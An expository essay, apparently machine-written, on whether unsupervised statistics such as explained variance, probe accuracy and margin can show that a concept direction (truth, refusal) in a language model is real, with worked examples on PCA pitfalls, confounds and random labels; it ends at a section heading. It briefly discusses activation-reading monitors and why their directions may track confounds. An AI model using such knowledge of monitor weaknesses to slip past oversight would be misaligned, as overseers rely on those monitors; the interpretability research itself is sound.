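# Can unsupervised statistics show that a concept direction in a neural network is real?

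## How concept directions are extracted and what it means for one to be real

A concept direction is a unit vector in a neural network's internal space that researchers claim corresponds to a human concept, such as the truth of a statement or the refusal of a request. To find one, they run a language model on texts that differ in the concept, record the numbers the network computes, and look for the direction along which those numbers differ. They then need a reason to believe that the direction corresponds to the concept. Often they rely on a statistic computed from the same numbers, such as the accuracy of a classifier or the share of variance along the direction.

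Companies now build monitors on such directions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind classifiers that read Gemini's internal state and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Classifiers trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. At Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that deploying monitors that read internal activations is more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

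### Activations and contrast pairs

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of d numbers for each one, with d usually in the thousands. Every layer adds something to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling step, as

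h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Attention (Attn) moves information between tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's list of numbers separately. Both add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it, whether or not later layers use it.

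Researchers look for concept directions because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. If the hypothesis holds, projecting an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation makes the model behave as if the concept were more present. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings but has known exceptions, such as features distributed over several interacting subspaces.

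Truth is a convenient concept to study because true and false statements are easy to write. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, generated thousands of them from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and ran them through Meta's LLaMA-2 models. "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "The city of Tokyo is in Poland" form a contrast pair, meaning two inputs built to differ in the concept and, ideally, in nothing else. This pair also differs in its last word, and "Japan" is the more likely continuation. Across the city statements, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text.

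Researchers must also choose which token position to take activations from. Marks and Tegmark copied activations, one position at a time, from a prompt ending in a true statement into a prompt ending in a false one, and checked which copies moved the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE. One influential group of activations was at the statement's last word and the full stop after it. They used the activations from the full stop. When they used the last word instead, the leading directions of variance sometimes sorted statements by that word, with everything ending in "China" in one cluster regardless of truth.

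It isn't obvious why a network trained to predict text would separate true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this can happen. In the paper's training data, true statements appear alongside other true statements and false ones alongside other false ones, so distinguishing the two kinds of text helps a network predict the next statement. The paper's one-layer transformer memorised individual facts within a few steps and separated true from false along a line much later.

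### Three extractors

In each pair of statements, h₊ is the activation of the true statement and h₋ is the activation of the false one. Their difference is δ = h₊ − h₋, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of h₊ and h₋ across pairs.

The simplest extractor is the difference of means:

v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

Taking the difference between the two groups' mean activations involves no fitting. As Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, the resulting direction includes every property that differs on average between the groups. If the true statements are also shorter, the direction includes length too.

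A popular alternative applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance in a set of vectors, to the paired differences. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, proceed as follows. They wrap each statement in a prompt that mentions the concept, for instance one that ends "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is", and take the activation at the last token. They divide the statements into pairs, usually between 5 and 128 of them, subtract one activation from the other within each pair, and rescale each difference to length 1. The concept direction is the first principal component (PC1) of the rescaled differences d₁, …, dₙ, whose average is d̄:

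v = the unit vector u that maximises Σ (u · (dᵢ − d̄))²

The order of subtraction matters because PCA subtracts the average of its inputs before computing the directions of greatest variance. If every difference ran from false to true, that step would remove the difference the researcher wants. Zou and colleagues avoid this by pairing statements at random or, for behaviours such as honesty, by flipping the sign of every other difference. The average is then near zero, and the component that the pairs share shows up as variance. PC1 is still only the axis of greatest variance, which need not be the concept's. Its sign is also arbitrary, since v and −v fit equally well, so the researcher needs some other way to determine which of them means "true".

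The third extractor is the logistic probe, a linear classifier. With labels y = +1 for true and −1 for false, it models

P(true | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and chooses the weights w and the offset b to minimise Σ log(1 + e^−y(w·h + b)) over the training examples. The direction is v = w / ‖w‖. In the linear version that Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline, the probe averages w·h over all the tokens of a prompt.

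The difference of means and the logistic probe can give different directions even when the data are clean. Marks and Tegmark describe a situation where this happens, and it can be illustrated in two dimensions. Suppose truth contributes +1 or −1 along (1, 0). An unrelated feature, such as the formality of the wording, contributes between −1 and 1 along (0.6, 0.8) and is no more common in true statements than in false ones. The difference of means is then (1, 0), the truth direction. Logistic regression on separable data instead converges to the separator with the widest margin. Here that is (0.8, −0.6), because it is perpendicular to the formality direction and so formality has no effect on the probe's output. The two directions have a cosine of 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees, and both classify every statement correctly.

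Either vector could be called the truth direction. (0.8, −0.6) is better for reading truth off an activation, and (1, 0) is better for changing it, because adding (0.8, −0.6) raises truth by 1.25 but also lowers formality by 0.75. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) identifies the same ambiguity in the hypothesis itself. "Linear representation" can mean that the differences within pairs all lie along one line, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector changes the concept and nothing else. The paper proves that measuring and changing a concept correspond to two different vectors, which coincide only if angles and lengths are suitably redefined. The two vectors probably differ often. Many researchers suspect that networks store more features than they have dimensions, and if so, the features'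 directions cannot all be perpendicular.

### The statistics

A direction v gives every text x a score s(x) = v·h(x). In the table, m₊ and m₋ are the average scores of the true and false statements, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations.

| Statistic | Formula | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance of the k-th component | λₖ / (λ₁ + … + λ_d), where the λ are the variances along the principal components | No |
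| Accuracy | share of examples for which s + b has the same sign as y | Yes |
| AUROC | P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋), for a random true and a random false example | Yes |
| d-prime | (m₊ − m₋) / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2) | Yes |
| Margin | smallest value of y(s + b) over the examples | Yes |
| Mean cosine between pair differences | average of δᵢ·δⱼ / (‖δᵢ‖ ‖δⱼ‖) over all i < j | Yes, to order each pair |
| Split-half agreement | v_A · v_B, for directions extracted from two halves of the data | Only if the extractor does |

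To interpret explained variance, one must know which vectors went into the PCA. Zou and colleagues' method uses paired differences. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, instead computes explained variance on the pooled activations of both groups and calls the result coherence. Henry warns that the leading direction of a pooled set may reflect variation within the groups and be unrelated to the difference between them.

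Accuracy can be measured in ways that have different chance levels. Ribeiro and colleagues, who study a direction for code correctness, use two. In the first, the correct program must score higher than one incorrect program, so guessing gives 50%. In the second, it must score highest among four candidates, so guessing gives 25%. An accuracy of 41% is therefore worse than chance on the first measure but a fair success on the second.

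AUROC and d-prime carry much the same information when the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. In that case AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a d-prime of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76, 2 gives 0.92 and 3 gives 0.98. AUROC can rise very little after that because its maximum is 1, while d-prime and the margin can keep growing. Although this makes them look more informative, a larger value does not always mean a better direction. In the two-dimensional example, truth lies along (1, 0), which has a margin of 0.4 and a d-prime of about 5.8. The tilted direction (0.8, −0.6) scores higher on both, with a margin of 0.8 and an infinite d-prime, because the scores within each group are identical along it.

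Some papers report a relative of d-prime that does not refer to any one direction. Henry's separation is the distance between the two means divided by the groups' spread in all d dimensions:

S = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋))

where tr Σ is the sum of a group's variances over every dimension. The two are on very different scales. If the spread were equal in each of 4,096 dimensions, S would be the d-prime along the difference of means divided by 64, so that an unimpressive-looking 0.1 would correspond to a d-prime of 6.4. Real activations spread very unevenly, and Henry notes that two layers with the same S can differ in how well a classifier could separate the groups.

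The two cosine statistics have a weakness of their own. Park and colleagues show that stretching and shearing the space of a model's final activations, while making the opposite change to the vectors for its output words, changes the cosines between directions but leaves every prediction the same. So the model's behaviour doesn't determine what a cosine of 0.8 means, and it needs a comparison, such as other directions in the same layer, before anyone can call it high. Split-half agreement also rises with sample size. With enough data, the noise in each half averages out, and any stable difference between the groups, including a confound, gives an agreement near 1.

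### What "unsupervised" covers

Researchers use the word "unsupervised" loosely. Zou and colleagues call their method unsupervised, and its PCA step runs without labels, but they use labels to choose the direction's sign and the layer. In one experiment on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, they used 25 labelled examples from another dataset to make both choices. To find a direction for honesty, they tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person and compare the activations. The statements are unlabelled, but the instruction effectively serves as a label.

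A statistic is unsupervised in the strict sense if we can compute it without labels. Examples are explained variance, the gap between clusters found by an algorithm such as k-means, and the split-half agreement of PCA directions, ignoring sign. A statistic is unsupervised in the loose sense if it uses the contrast set's labels but no independent check that those labels describe what is being separated. Accuracy, AUROC, d-prime, margin and the mean cosine between pair differences are unsupervised in this sense when computed from the contrast set alone.

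Accuracy can be called unsupervised even though a probe is trained on labels, because the labels only divide the examples into two groups and don't establish which concept separates them. If every true statement in the set is also the more probable one, the labels "true" and "probable" divide the set identically, and the probe's accuracy is the same under either name.

### Four claims in one word

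"The direction is real" can mean at least four things:

1. Structure: the data vary or separate along the direction more than chance would produce.
2. Identity: that structure is the named concept and not a correlate.
3. Reproducibility: another fair extraction, with different examples, wording or method, would return the same direction.
4. Use: the model's later computation depends on it.

A common failure is to find a direction that captures real structure in the data but not the intended concept. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that statements about cities separate cleanly into true and false, and that the same statements with "not" inserted also separate, but in the opposite direction. A direction from the first set that ranks "Tokyo is in Japan" above "Tokyo is in Poland" will therefore tend to rank "Tokyo is not in Japan" above "Tokyo is not in Poland". They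 suggest that such a direction may track how closely the two names are associated. No statistic computed on the original city statements could have revealed this, because association and truth go together in those statements. The two sets do line up in later layers, so a better candidate for a truth direction may well exist there. Even then, Marks and Tegmark concede that simple, uncontroversial statements like theirs cannot be used to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

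Carefully constructed pairs do not guarantee that a direction represents the intended concept either. Ribeiro and colleagues made small edits that each introduce a single bug into a working program, so the two versions should differ in little except correctness. On one benchmark, the resulting direction separated these pairs with high accuracy but did not work for ranking the benchmark's own candidate programs, so it was not tracking correctness in general.

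The earlier two-dimensional example shows that a direction can pass the identity test without being reproducible. Scores along (0.8, −0.6) depend only on truth, so the direction passes the identity test as well as any direction could. But a second researcher who takes the difference of means from the same data gets a vector 37 degrees away, even though neither researcher has made a mistake.

People often argue for reproducibility from accuracy, and I think the inference is weaker than it looks.

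Zou and colleagues extracted truthfulness directions from three different sets of examples and tested them on TruthfulQA. With LLaMA-2-Chat-70B the accuracies were 65.9%, 69.8% and 69.8%, and they took this similarity to show that the model's internal concept of truthfulness is consistent. But different directions can classify equally well, as the pair above does. The cosines between the three directions would test consistency more directly.

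A concept direction can be reproducible even if the model doesn't use it, because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it. Suppose a middle layer adds the truth value of a statement to the stream, but the task is only to count the statement's words. The truth value stays in the sum, so every extractor recovers it from either half of the data, and deleting it doesn't change the model's answer. Barez and colleagues make the general point that activations can hold leftover information that later computation never uses. Use also depends on the task, since the same direction might matter a great deal if the task were to judge whether the statement is true.

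Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reading a direction from activations shows only a correlation. They propose testing it further by stimulating or suppressing the direction, removing it to see whether performance drops, and restoring it to see whether performance recovers. These tests require intervening on the model, so they can't be computed from recorded activations alone. Their results can also differ from what classification accuracy would suggest. Marks and Tegmark found probes that classified about equally well but differed greatly in how much they changed the model's answers.

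A later claim among the four can be true even when an earlier one is false. For example, a direction can affect the model even if it is named after the wrong concept. Marks and Tegmark also built a direction from likely and unlikely text unrelated to facts. It classified truth poorly across their datasets, yet adding it to activations considerably shifted the model's true-or-false answers.

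## Theory: what explained variance can and cannot show

PCA gives the explained variance of each direction it extracts. A figure like 60% means that the vectors vary a lot along one line, but not necessarily that one concept accounts for most of the difference between, say, true and false statements. Whether the line has anything to do with the concept depends on whether the PCA subtracted the average difference first and on what else varies in the data.

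### What PCA finds in pair differences

Split each pair's difference into two parts:

d = m + ε

Here m is the average difference over all pairs, the same vector that the difference of means rescales to length 1. The remainder ε is specific to the pair and averages zero. Call its covariance matrix S. Along a unit vector u, the average squared projection is

mean of (u·d)² = (u·m)² + uᵀSu = uᵀ(mmᵀ + S)u

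The u that maximises this quantity is the top eigenvector of mmᵀ + S, and PCA without centring returns it as PC1. Standard PCA first subtracts the mean m, which leaves only ε. Its PC1 is therefore the top eigenvector of S, which depends only on how the pairs differ from one another.

Suppose the concept is truth, and m has length 2 along axis 1, so truth contributes 4 to the average squared length. The pairs also differ in a nuisance feature, such as formality, which averages zero across pairs but has variance 9 along axis 2. Another 100 axes each carry noise with variance 0.02, which adds 2 in total. The table shows what PCA returns when the nuisance variance is 9 and when it is 1. For uncentred PCA, the percentages are shares of the average squared length.

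| PCA | Nuisance variance | PC1 | PC1's share | Concept axis's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncentred | 9 | nuisance | 9/15 = 60% | 27% |
| Uncentred | 1 | concept | 4/7 = 57% | 57% |
| Centred | 9 | nuisance | 9/11 = 82% | 0% |
| Centred | 1 | nuisance | 1/3 = 33% | 0% |

The two uncentred analyses give different directions with nearly the same explained variance, and the wrong direction explains slightly more. The highest explained variance in the table, 82%, comes from an analysis in which the concept has disappeared.

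When m is perpendicular to the noise's main axes, uncentred PC1 is the concept if ‖m‖² is larger than the noise variance along each other axis, regardless of the total noise. With ‖m‖² = 4, a nuisance variance of 1 and 100 minor axes of variance 0.5 each, PC1 would still be exactly the concept, but its explained variance would be only 4/55, or about 7%. So low explained variance isn't a good reason to reject a direction either.

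A nuisance can partly align with the concept direction. Suppose it has variance 4 along a line at 45 degrees to truth. Uncentred PC1 then lies 22.5 degrees from both the truth and nuisance directions and explains 68% of the variance, more than the 57% for the pure truth direction. The difference of means would still recover the truth axis given enough pairs, because this nuisance averages to zero.

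Zou and colleagues' remedy is to reverse about half of the differences. This leaves every (u·d)² unchanged, so centred PCA on the reversed set gives the same answer as uncentred PCA on the original set. Reversal restores the concept's contribution without reducing the nuisance's, so with a nuisance variance of 9, PC1 would still be the nuisance. They also rescale every difference to length 1, which helps because pairs with an extreme nuisance value no longer count for more than the rest. If the nuisance follows a bell curve, rescaling lowers its share from 60% to about 41% and raises the concept's from 27% to about 39%, which leaves the nuisance narrowly first.

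Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, used the same reversal to find a direction between terse and deliberate reasoning, and added a check that would detect such a nuisance. They extracted PC1 from about 4,000 pairs of fast and slow solutions to maths problems, then tested how accurately it separated fast-minus-slow differences from slow-minus-fast ones on about 2,000 further pairs. Accuracy was at or near 100% in the last few layers, whereas a nuisance that averages zero would give about 50%. The check needs labels, and it can't detect a confound that differs consistently between fast and slow solutions. Lin and colleagues handled one such confound, position in the text, by cutting both solutions to about the same length.

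### A library that subtracted the concept

*Two bugs in repeng*, by bamdad, describes how centring removed a concept in repeng, a Python library for extracting steering vectors. A natural way to get a vector for one concept is to keep the positive prompt fixed ("Tell me about oceans.") and vary the negative prompt over a list of baseline words. Every difference is then h₊ − h₋ᵢ with the same h₊, and their average is h₊ minus the mean of the negatives. Centring subtracts this average, which cancels h₊ and leaves only the variation among the negatives, so a prompt about volcanoes would have produced the same direction.

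bamdad compared the library's output with the top component of the negatives alone and found a cosine of 1.000 at every layer, ignoring sign, as the algebra requires. Split-half agreement was about 0.1 to 0.4, against about 0.98 for the difference of means on the same data. The low agreement makes sense if no single direction dominates the variation in an assorted list of words. The 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, however. Both halves contain the same h₊, so much of the agreement is built in, and the direction may reflect anything that sets this one prompt apart from the average baseline prompt.

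bamdad limits the claim to a fixed positive prompt, but centring also subtracts m when the positives vary, unless some differences are reversed. What can survive is variation in the concept's strength. If truth contributed 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, the concept axis would have 8% of the centred variance rather than 0% when the nuisance variance is 9. A concept whose strength varies a lot can therefore come out as PC1 even though the procedure has removed its average. This may be why such a flaw can go unnoticed in ordinary use.

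The library also returned different vectors from identical inputs. For activations with more than 500 dimensions, its PCA routine used an approximate solver that relies on random numbers, and repeng did not fix the seed. Strong concepts gave stable vectors, but for weak or abstract ones the cosine between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. This is probably because, when the first two components have similar variances, a mixture of them captures almost as much variance as PC1, so an approximate solver can return either component or a mixture. The exact solver (`svd_solver='full'`) removes the randomness. Switching to it before measuring how repeatable an extraction is avoids attributing the software's instability to the model.

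### Massive activations

Some of the directions with the most variance in language models have little to do with what a text is about. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ran PCA on 65,705 activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The first principal component (PC1) explained 5% of the variance in the embeddings, 59% at layer 2 and about 93% at layers 3 and 4. Its share fell to 6% after the model's final normalisation step. In three copies of the model with random weights, PC1 explained between 4% and 5% of the variance at layers 3 and 4.

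The cause is massive activations, which are enormous values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first. Early MLP layers produce them, and they create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention largely regardless of content. Very few such tokens are enough to dominate the variance. Suppose the first token of every 128-token text is displaced from the other tokens' average along the same axis, by 60 times their typical distance from that average. That axis then holds about 96.5% of the variance.

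Delisle and Tan tested this by dropping the first token of each text. PC1's share of the variance fell from 96.6% to 2.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.7% to 3.9% in GPT-2. But it stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 88% in Pythia-160M, so dropping the first token does not fix the problem in every model.

This PC1 meets three of the four meanings of "real" from the previous section. The structure exists, PCA finds it reliably, and the model depends on it. For the last point, Delisle and Tan cite earlier work in which removing individual weights that generate massive activations severely degraded language models. PC1 fails the fourth meaning because it doesn't represent a concept like truth. Comparing the model with untrained networks, as a later section discusses, would correctly classify PC1 as learned but would not identify what it is.

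These figures come from pooled activations. Subtracting within pairs cancels a massive activation when both texts have it at the position used, because its size often depends little on the input. If only one text has it, that pair's difference can outweigh all the others. Henry's coherence is more vulnerable to massive activations because it uses pooled activations. It can also diverge from separation even without outliers. In one of Henry's examples, coherence peaked well before separation reached its deepest peak, and was already falling by then.

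Explained variance is also a common score for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that approximate activations as sums of a few learned features. Massive activations inflate this score. If PC1 holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reproduces PC1 almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the variance outside PC1 is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained fraction of the total variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

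### Random walks

PC1 can explain most of the variance even when no direction is special, if each vector is the previous one plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that PC1 explains about 60% of the variance of a long random walk when the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps.

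Independent steps in such a space are almost perpendicular. Scale them to have average squared length 1, and let x_t be the position after t steps. Two positions x_s and x_t share only the steps up to the earlier of the two, so x_s·x_t ≈ min(s, t). These dot products determine the variances along the principal components. After centring, the eigenvectors of the n × n matrix of dot products are cosine waves in t, with eigenvalues

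λₖ ≈ n² / (π²k²)

These add up to n²/6, so the k-th component explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance. PC1 explains 61%, PC2 15% and the first twelve components about 95%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found that the paths closely matched the predicted curves. Along PC1, the walk follows half a cosine wave, moving steadily from one end to the other, which is easy to mistake for a meaningful trend. In a second walk, PC1 would also explain 61% of the variance but would point in an unrelated direction.

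The result holds for any distribution of steps with zero mean and finite covariance, as long as the steps spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. If the steps share a constant drift, PC1 of a long walk is the drift direction. The effect depends on each position retaining the earlier steps. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analyse a walk that a force pulls back towards the origin. If the pull removes 10% of the position at every step, PC1's share over 1,000 steps is only about 2%. If it removes the whole position each time, the vectors are independent samples and the components have roughly equal shares, apart from the spread PCA creates by sorting them.

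An ordinary contrast set has one activation from each of several separate texts, all at one layer. It is at the independent end of this range, so the random-walk result doesn't explain why its PC1 would hold 60% of the variance. A small sample might explain it, because n differences span at most n − 1 dimensions after centring. With five pairs, the fewest that Zou and colleagues usually use, PC1 must explain at least 25% of the variance.

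A random walk is a better model when a dataset contains successive values of a running sum, such as the residual stream across layers. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) pools final-token activations from all layers and many prompts, and its PCA plots show smooth curves ordered by layer. Even a short random walk also produces smooth curves ordered by step. With 32 positions separated by equal, perpendicular steps, PC1 already explains 61% of the variance. The curves alone are therefore weak evidence that the layers follow a structured path. But real layer updates are neither equal nor independent, so a fair comparison needs a simulation matched to the data.

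*Progressive Cramming* (2026) compares the path an optimiser takes through a language model's input space with simulated random walks. The walks keep the sizes of the real steps but shuffle their order and point them in random directions. For models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, the real path needed 82% to 89% as many components as the random walk to reach 99% of the variance, so most of its apparent simplicity also appears in random walks. At the largest scale, the real path needed more components than the random walk.

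Training checkpoints raise the same problem, because each is the previous one plus an update. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns that turning points in PCA plots of training can be artefacts, and interprets one trend only because the loss on out-of-distribution data supports it. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) explains that gradual change over time or space can by itself produce oscillating principal components, even if nothing in the data oscillates.

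### Concepts with little variance

A concept can also be present in activations but account for very little of their variance. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that, at layer 25, the direction of a truth probe accounted for 1.01% of the variance on one task and 0.67% on another. Among directions perpendicular to the probe, the one with the most variance accounted for 32.6% and 36.0%. The first principal component of those activations would therefore capture something other than truth.

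One per cent is still well above average, since the average direction in a 4,096-dimensional space explains 0.02% of the variance. A difference of means might explain more than a probe direction does, because probes tend to tilt away from high-variance nuisances, as in the two-dimensional example in the previous section.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) claim more broadly, in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, that concept directions systematically avoid high-variance directions. They took differences of means for 27 concepts, such as male–female and country–capital, from the final layers of 17 models. But they used the variances of the unembedding matrix, which converts the final activation into a score for each token, so their result is not directly about variance in activations. They list this as a limitation.

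One test ranked the matrix's directions from highest to lowest variance, then added them in order until they accounted for half of a concept vector's squared length. On average, the directions added held 92.6% of the variance for concept vectors and 75.8% for random vectors, so concept vectors tended to lie further down the ranking. Three models were exceptions. Concept vectors were no further down than random vectors in Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, and were higher up in OLMoE-1B-7B.

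A difference of means can lie in low-variance directions simply because subtraction cancels whatever the paired words share. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with probes and SAE features, which involve no subtraction, and consider this artefact ruled out. The probe evidence looks weaker than they suggest. On their summary score, where more negative means lower variance, probe directions in Qwen2.5-3B average −0.185, but random vectors in the same model score −0.175. The SAE features score between −0.19 and −0.28, and these scores also need to be compared with those of random vectors.

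Whether a concept ranks high or low in explained variance can also depend on where a researcher takes the vectors from. When Acharya and colleagues built concept directions from the rows of the unembedding matrix, the result reversed and the concepts fell in high-variance directions.

Acharya and colleagues also tested whether rescaling by the unembedding covariance helps to carry a concept direction from one language to another. Over 68 combinations of model and language pair, the rescaled method beat the plain one 50.3% of the time. As a control, they kept the covariance's variances but replaced its directions with random ones. This version won 51.0% of the time, a difference well within chance (p = 0.95). The control separates an effect of the variances from an effect of the directions that have them, which an explained-variance figure cannot do, but it does not test whether concepts have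 low variance.

High variance is also a poor guide to what the model uses. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measures the angle between the main variance axes and the direction that determines the next token. At the final layer, the angle averaged between 73 and 82 degrees, depending on the prompts. Two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so we would expect a large angle if variance and prediction were unrelated. The paper proposes that models keep large variance away from the output so that it doesn't disturb the choice of token, but that explanation may be unnecessary.

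### When PCA does recover the concept

PCA finds the right direction under suitable conditions. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a theorem to this effect in *SAFE-Dict*, for a system that blocks dangerous actions by robots. For each concept, such as gasoline, a language model writes instructions that mention it. The concept's direction is the first principal component (PC1) of the robot model's activations on those instructions.

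The theorem models an activation as h = Ac + ε, where the columns of A are concept directions, c lists how active each concept is, and ε is noise. It has three premises. The first is concept-selective sampling, meaning that the texts activate the target concept and suppress the others, so that

E[hhᵀ] = λaaᵀ + Σ_noise

where a is the concept's direction and λ its strength. The second is bounded noise. The third is a spectral gap, meaning that the largest eigenvalue stays clearly above the second largest. Then, with high probability, the angle θ between PC1 and a satisfies

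sin θ ≤ constant × √(log d / n)

for n texts in d dimensions. Wen and colleagues sketch the proof in two steps. The average of hhᵀ over n texts approaches its true value at the rate √(log d / n). The Davis–Kahan theorem then limits how far the top eigenvector can rotate to roughly the remaining error divided by the gap. Because d enters only through its logarithm, thousands of dimensions cost little. With d = 4,096, the square root is 0.29 for 100 texts and 0.09 for 1,000.

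For PC1 to recover the concept direction a, the concept's λ must exceed the noise variance in every direction. Bounded noise is not enough. In the uncentred example with nuisance variance 9, the noise is bounded and the first two eigenvalues are well separated, with a gap of 5, yet more data only makes PC1 converge more reliably on the nuisance. The noise must also either be equally strong in all directions or have a as one of its principal axes. If the noise has neither property, a tilt like the 22.5 degrees above remains however large n becomes.

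Centring matters here too, because the theorem uses the uncentred E[hhᵀ]. If every instruction about gasoline activates the concept equally, standard PCA removes it by subtracting the mean, as repeng did with oceans. Uncentred PCA keeps the concept, along with everything else the instructions share, including any massive activations.

Concept-selective sampling is the premise most likely to fail, because it is hard to write text that varies only one concept. Most of Wen and colleagues' published example sentences for gasoline also mention a can or a container, and many involve carrying or moving it. If the resulting direction mixes gasoline with containers, the theorem no longer identifies it as the gasoline direction. Such a direction may still make a good filter, and Wen and colleagues report that SAFE-Dict reduced successful attacks by more than 70%.

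Explained variance cannot reveal this failure because it depends only on the eigenvalues. Rotating all the data together changes PC1's direction without changing any eigenvalue. The eigenvalues show whether there is a gap, but not which features the texts activated.

A confound can even raise the explained variance while pulling PC1 away from truth. Take the uncentred example with nuisance variance 1, where PC1 is truth and its share is 57%. Suppose the true statement in every pair is also the more probable text, and probability contributes 2 along a third axis. PC1 is then 45 degrees away from truth, but the average difference m has squared length 8 instead of 4, so PC1's share rises to 8/11, or 73%. The gap between the first two eigenvalues also grows from 3 to 7, which makes PC1 easier to estimate from a small sample.

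## Theory: why probe accuracy and wide margins come easily

Activations have thousands of dimensions, and in a space that large a linear probe can separate almost any two groups of examples, even groups chosen at random. High accuracy, d-prime and margin are therefore weaker evidence that a direction tracks a concept than they seem, even though, unlike explained variance, they use the labels.

### Counting the labellings a probe can fit

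In 1965 Thomas Cover published a formula for how many labellings of a set of points a linear classifier can fit. Give each of N points in d dimensions one of two labels, which can happen in 2^N ways. Assume the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of labellings that some hyperplane through the origin separates perfectly is then

C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ]

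Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. If a hyperplane that separates a labelling of the first N points passes through the new point, tilting it slightly puts that point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. If no such hyperplane exists, the labelling extends in only one way. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through the new point removes one dimension, so C(N, d−1) of the C(N, d) separable labellings extend in two ways, and C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1). Applying this recurrence repeatedly gives the formula.

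An offset b effectively gives a probe one extra dimension, so a probe in the plane can fit C(4, 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings of a square's four corners. It can't fit the two that give one diagonal pair of corners one label and the other pair the other label.

When N is no larger than d, the formula gives C(N, d) = 2^N. With 2,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, a probe can therefore reach 100% training accuracy on any labelling. As N grows, the fraction of labellings that hyperplanes through the origin can separate falls sharply around N = 2d, from about 98% at 8,000 examples to exactly half at 8,192 and about 1% at 8,400.

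Real activations may not be in general position. But Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022) note in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* that the threshold at N = 2d doesn't depend on the details of the data, as long as the points span all d dimensions. If they span fewer dimensions, that number replaces d.

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six language models and six datasets, and found that the labelled activations were often nearly linearly separable. Accuracy on new examples was often much lower. On one dataset, Common, none of their five methods exceeded 76%, even at its best layer.

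Perfect separation also leaves much of the direction undetermined. If 2,000 activations span 2,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, adding any vector from the remaining 2,096 to the probe's weights changes none of the training scores.

A wide margin doesn't rule out chance either. Clark and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems*, rederive Elizabeth Gardner's formula for the widest margin κ that a hyperplane can achieve on random labels. For large N and d,

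d/N = average of max(0, κ − z)²

where z follows a standard normal distribution and κ is in units of the data's standard deviation along any one direction. In 4,096 dimensions, κ is about 1.06 for 2,000 examples and 4.4 for 200. With 200 examples, then, a probe can put every coin-toss label at least 4.4 standard deviations on the correct side of its boundary.

The scores would look convincing on a plot. A result in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions* (2022) implies that each example's distance from the boundary of the widest-margin classifier behaves like the larger of κ and z. With 2,000 examples, about 86% would lie exactly at the margin, so a histogram would show two tall spikes with an empty gap between them. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) describes a more extreme effect called data piling, in which some direction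 gives all the examples within each group the same score. This happens whenever d is at least N − 1. The spread within each group is then zero, so d-prime on the training data is infinite.

### Random labels and the difference of means

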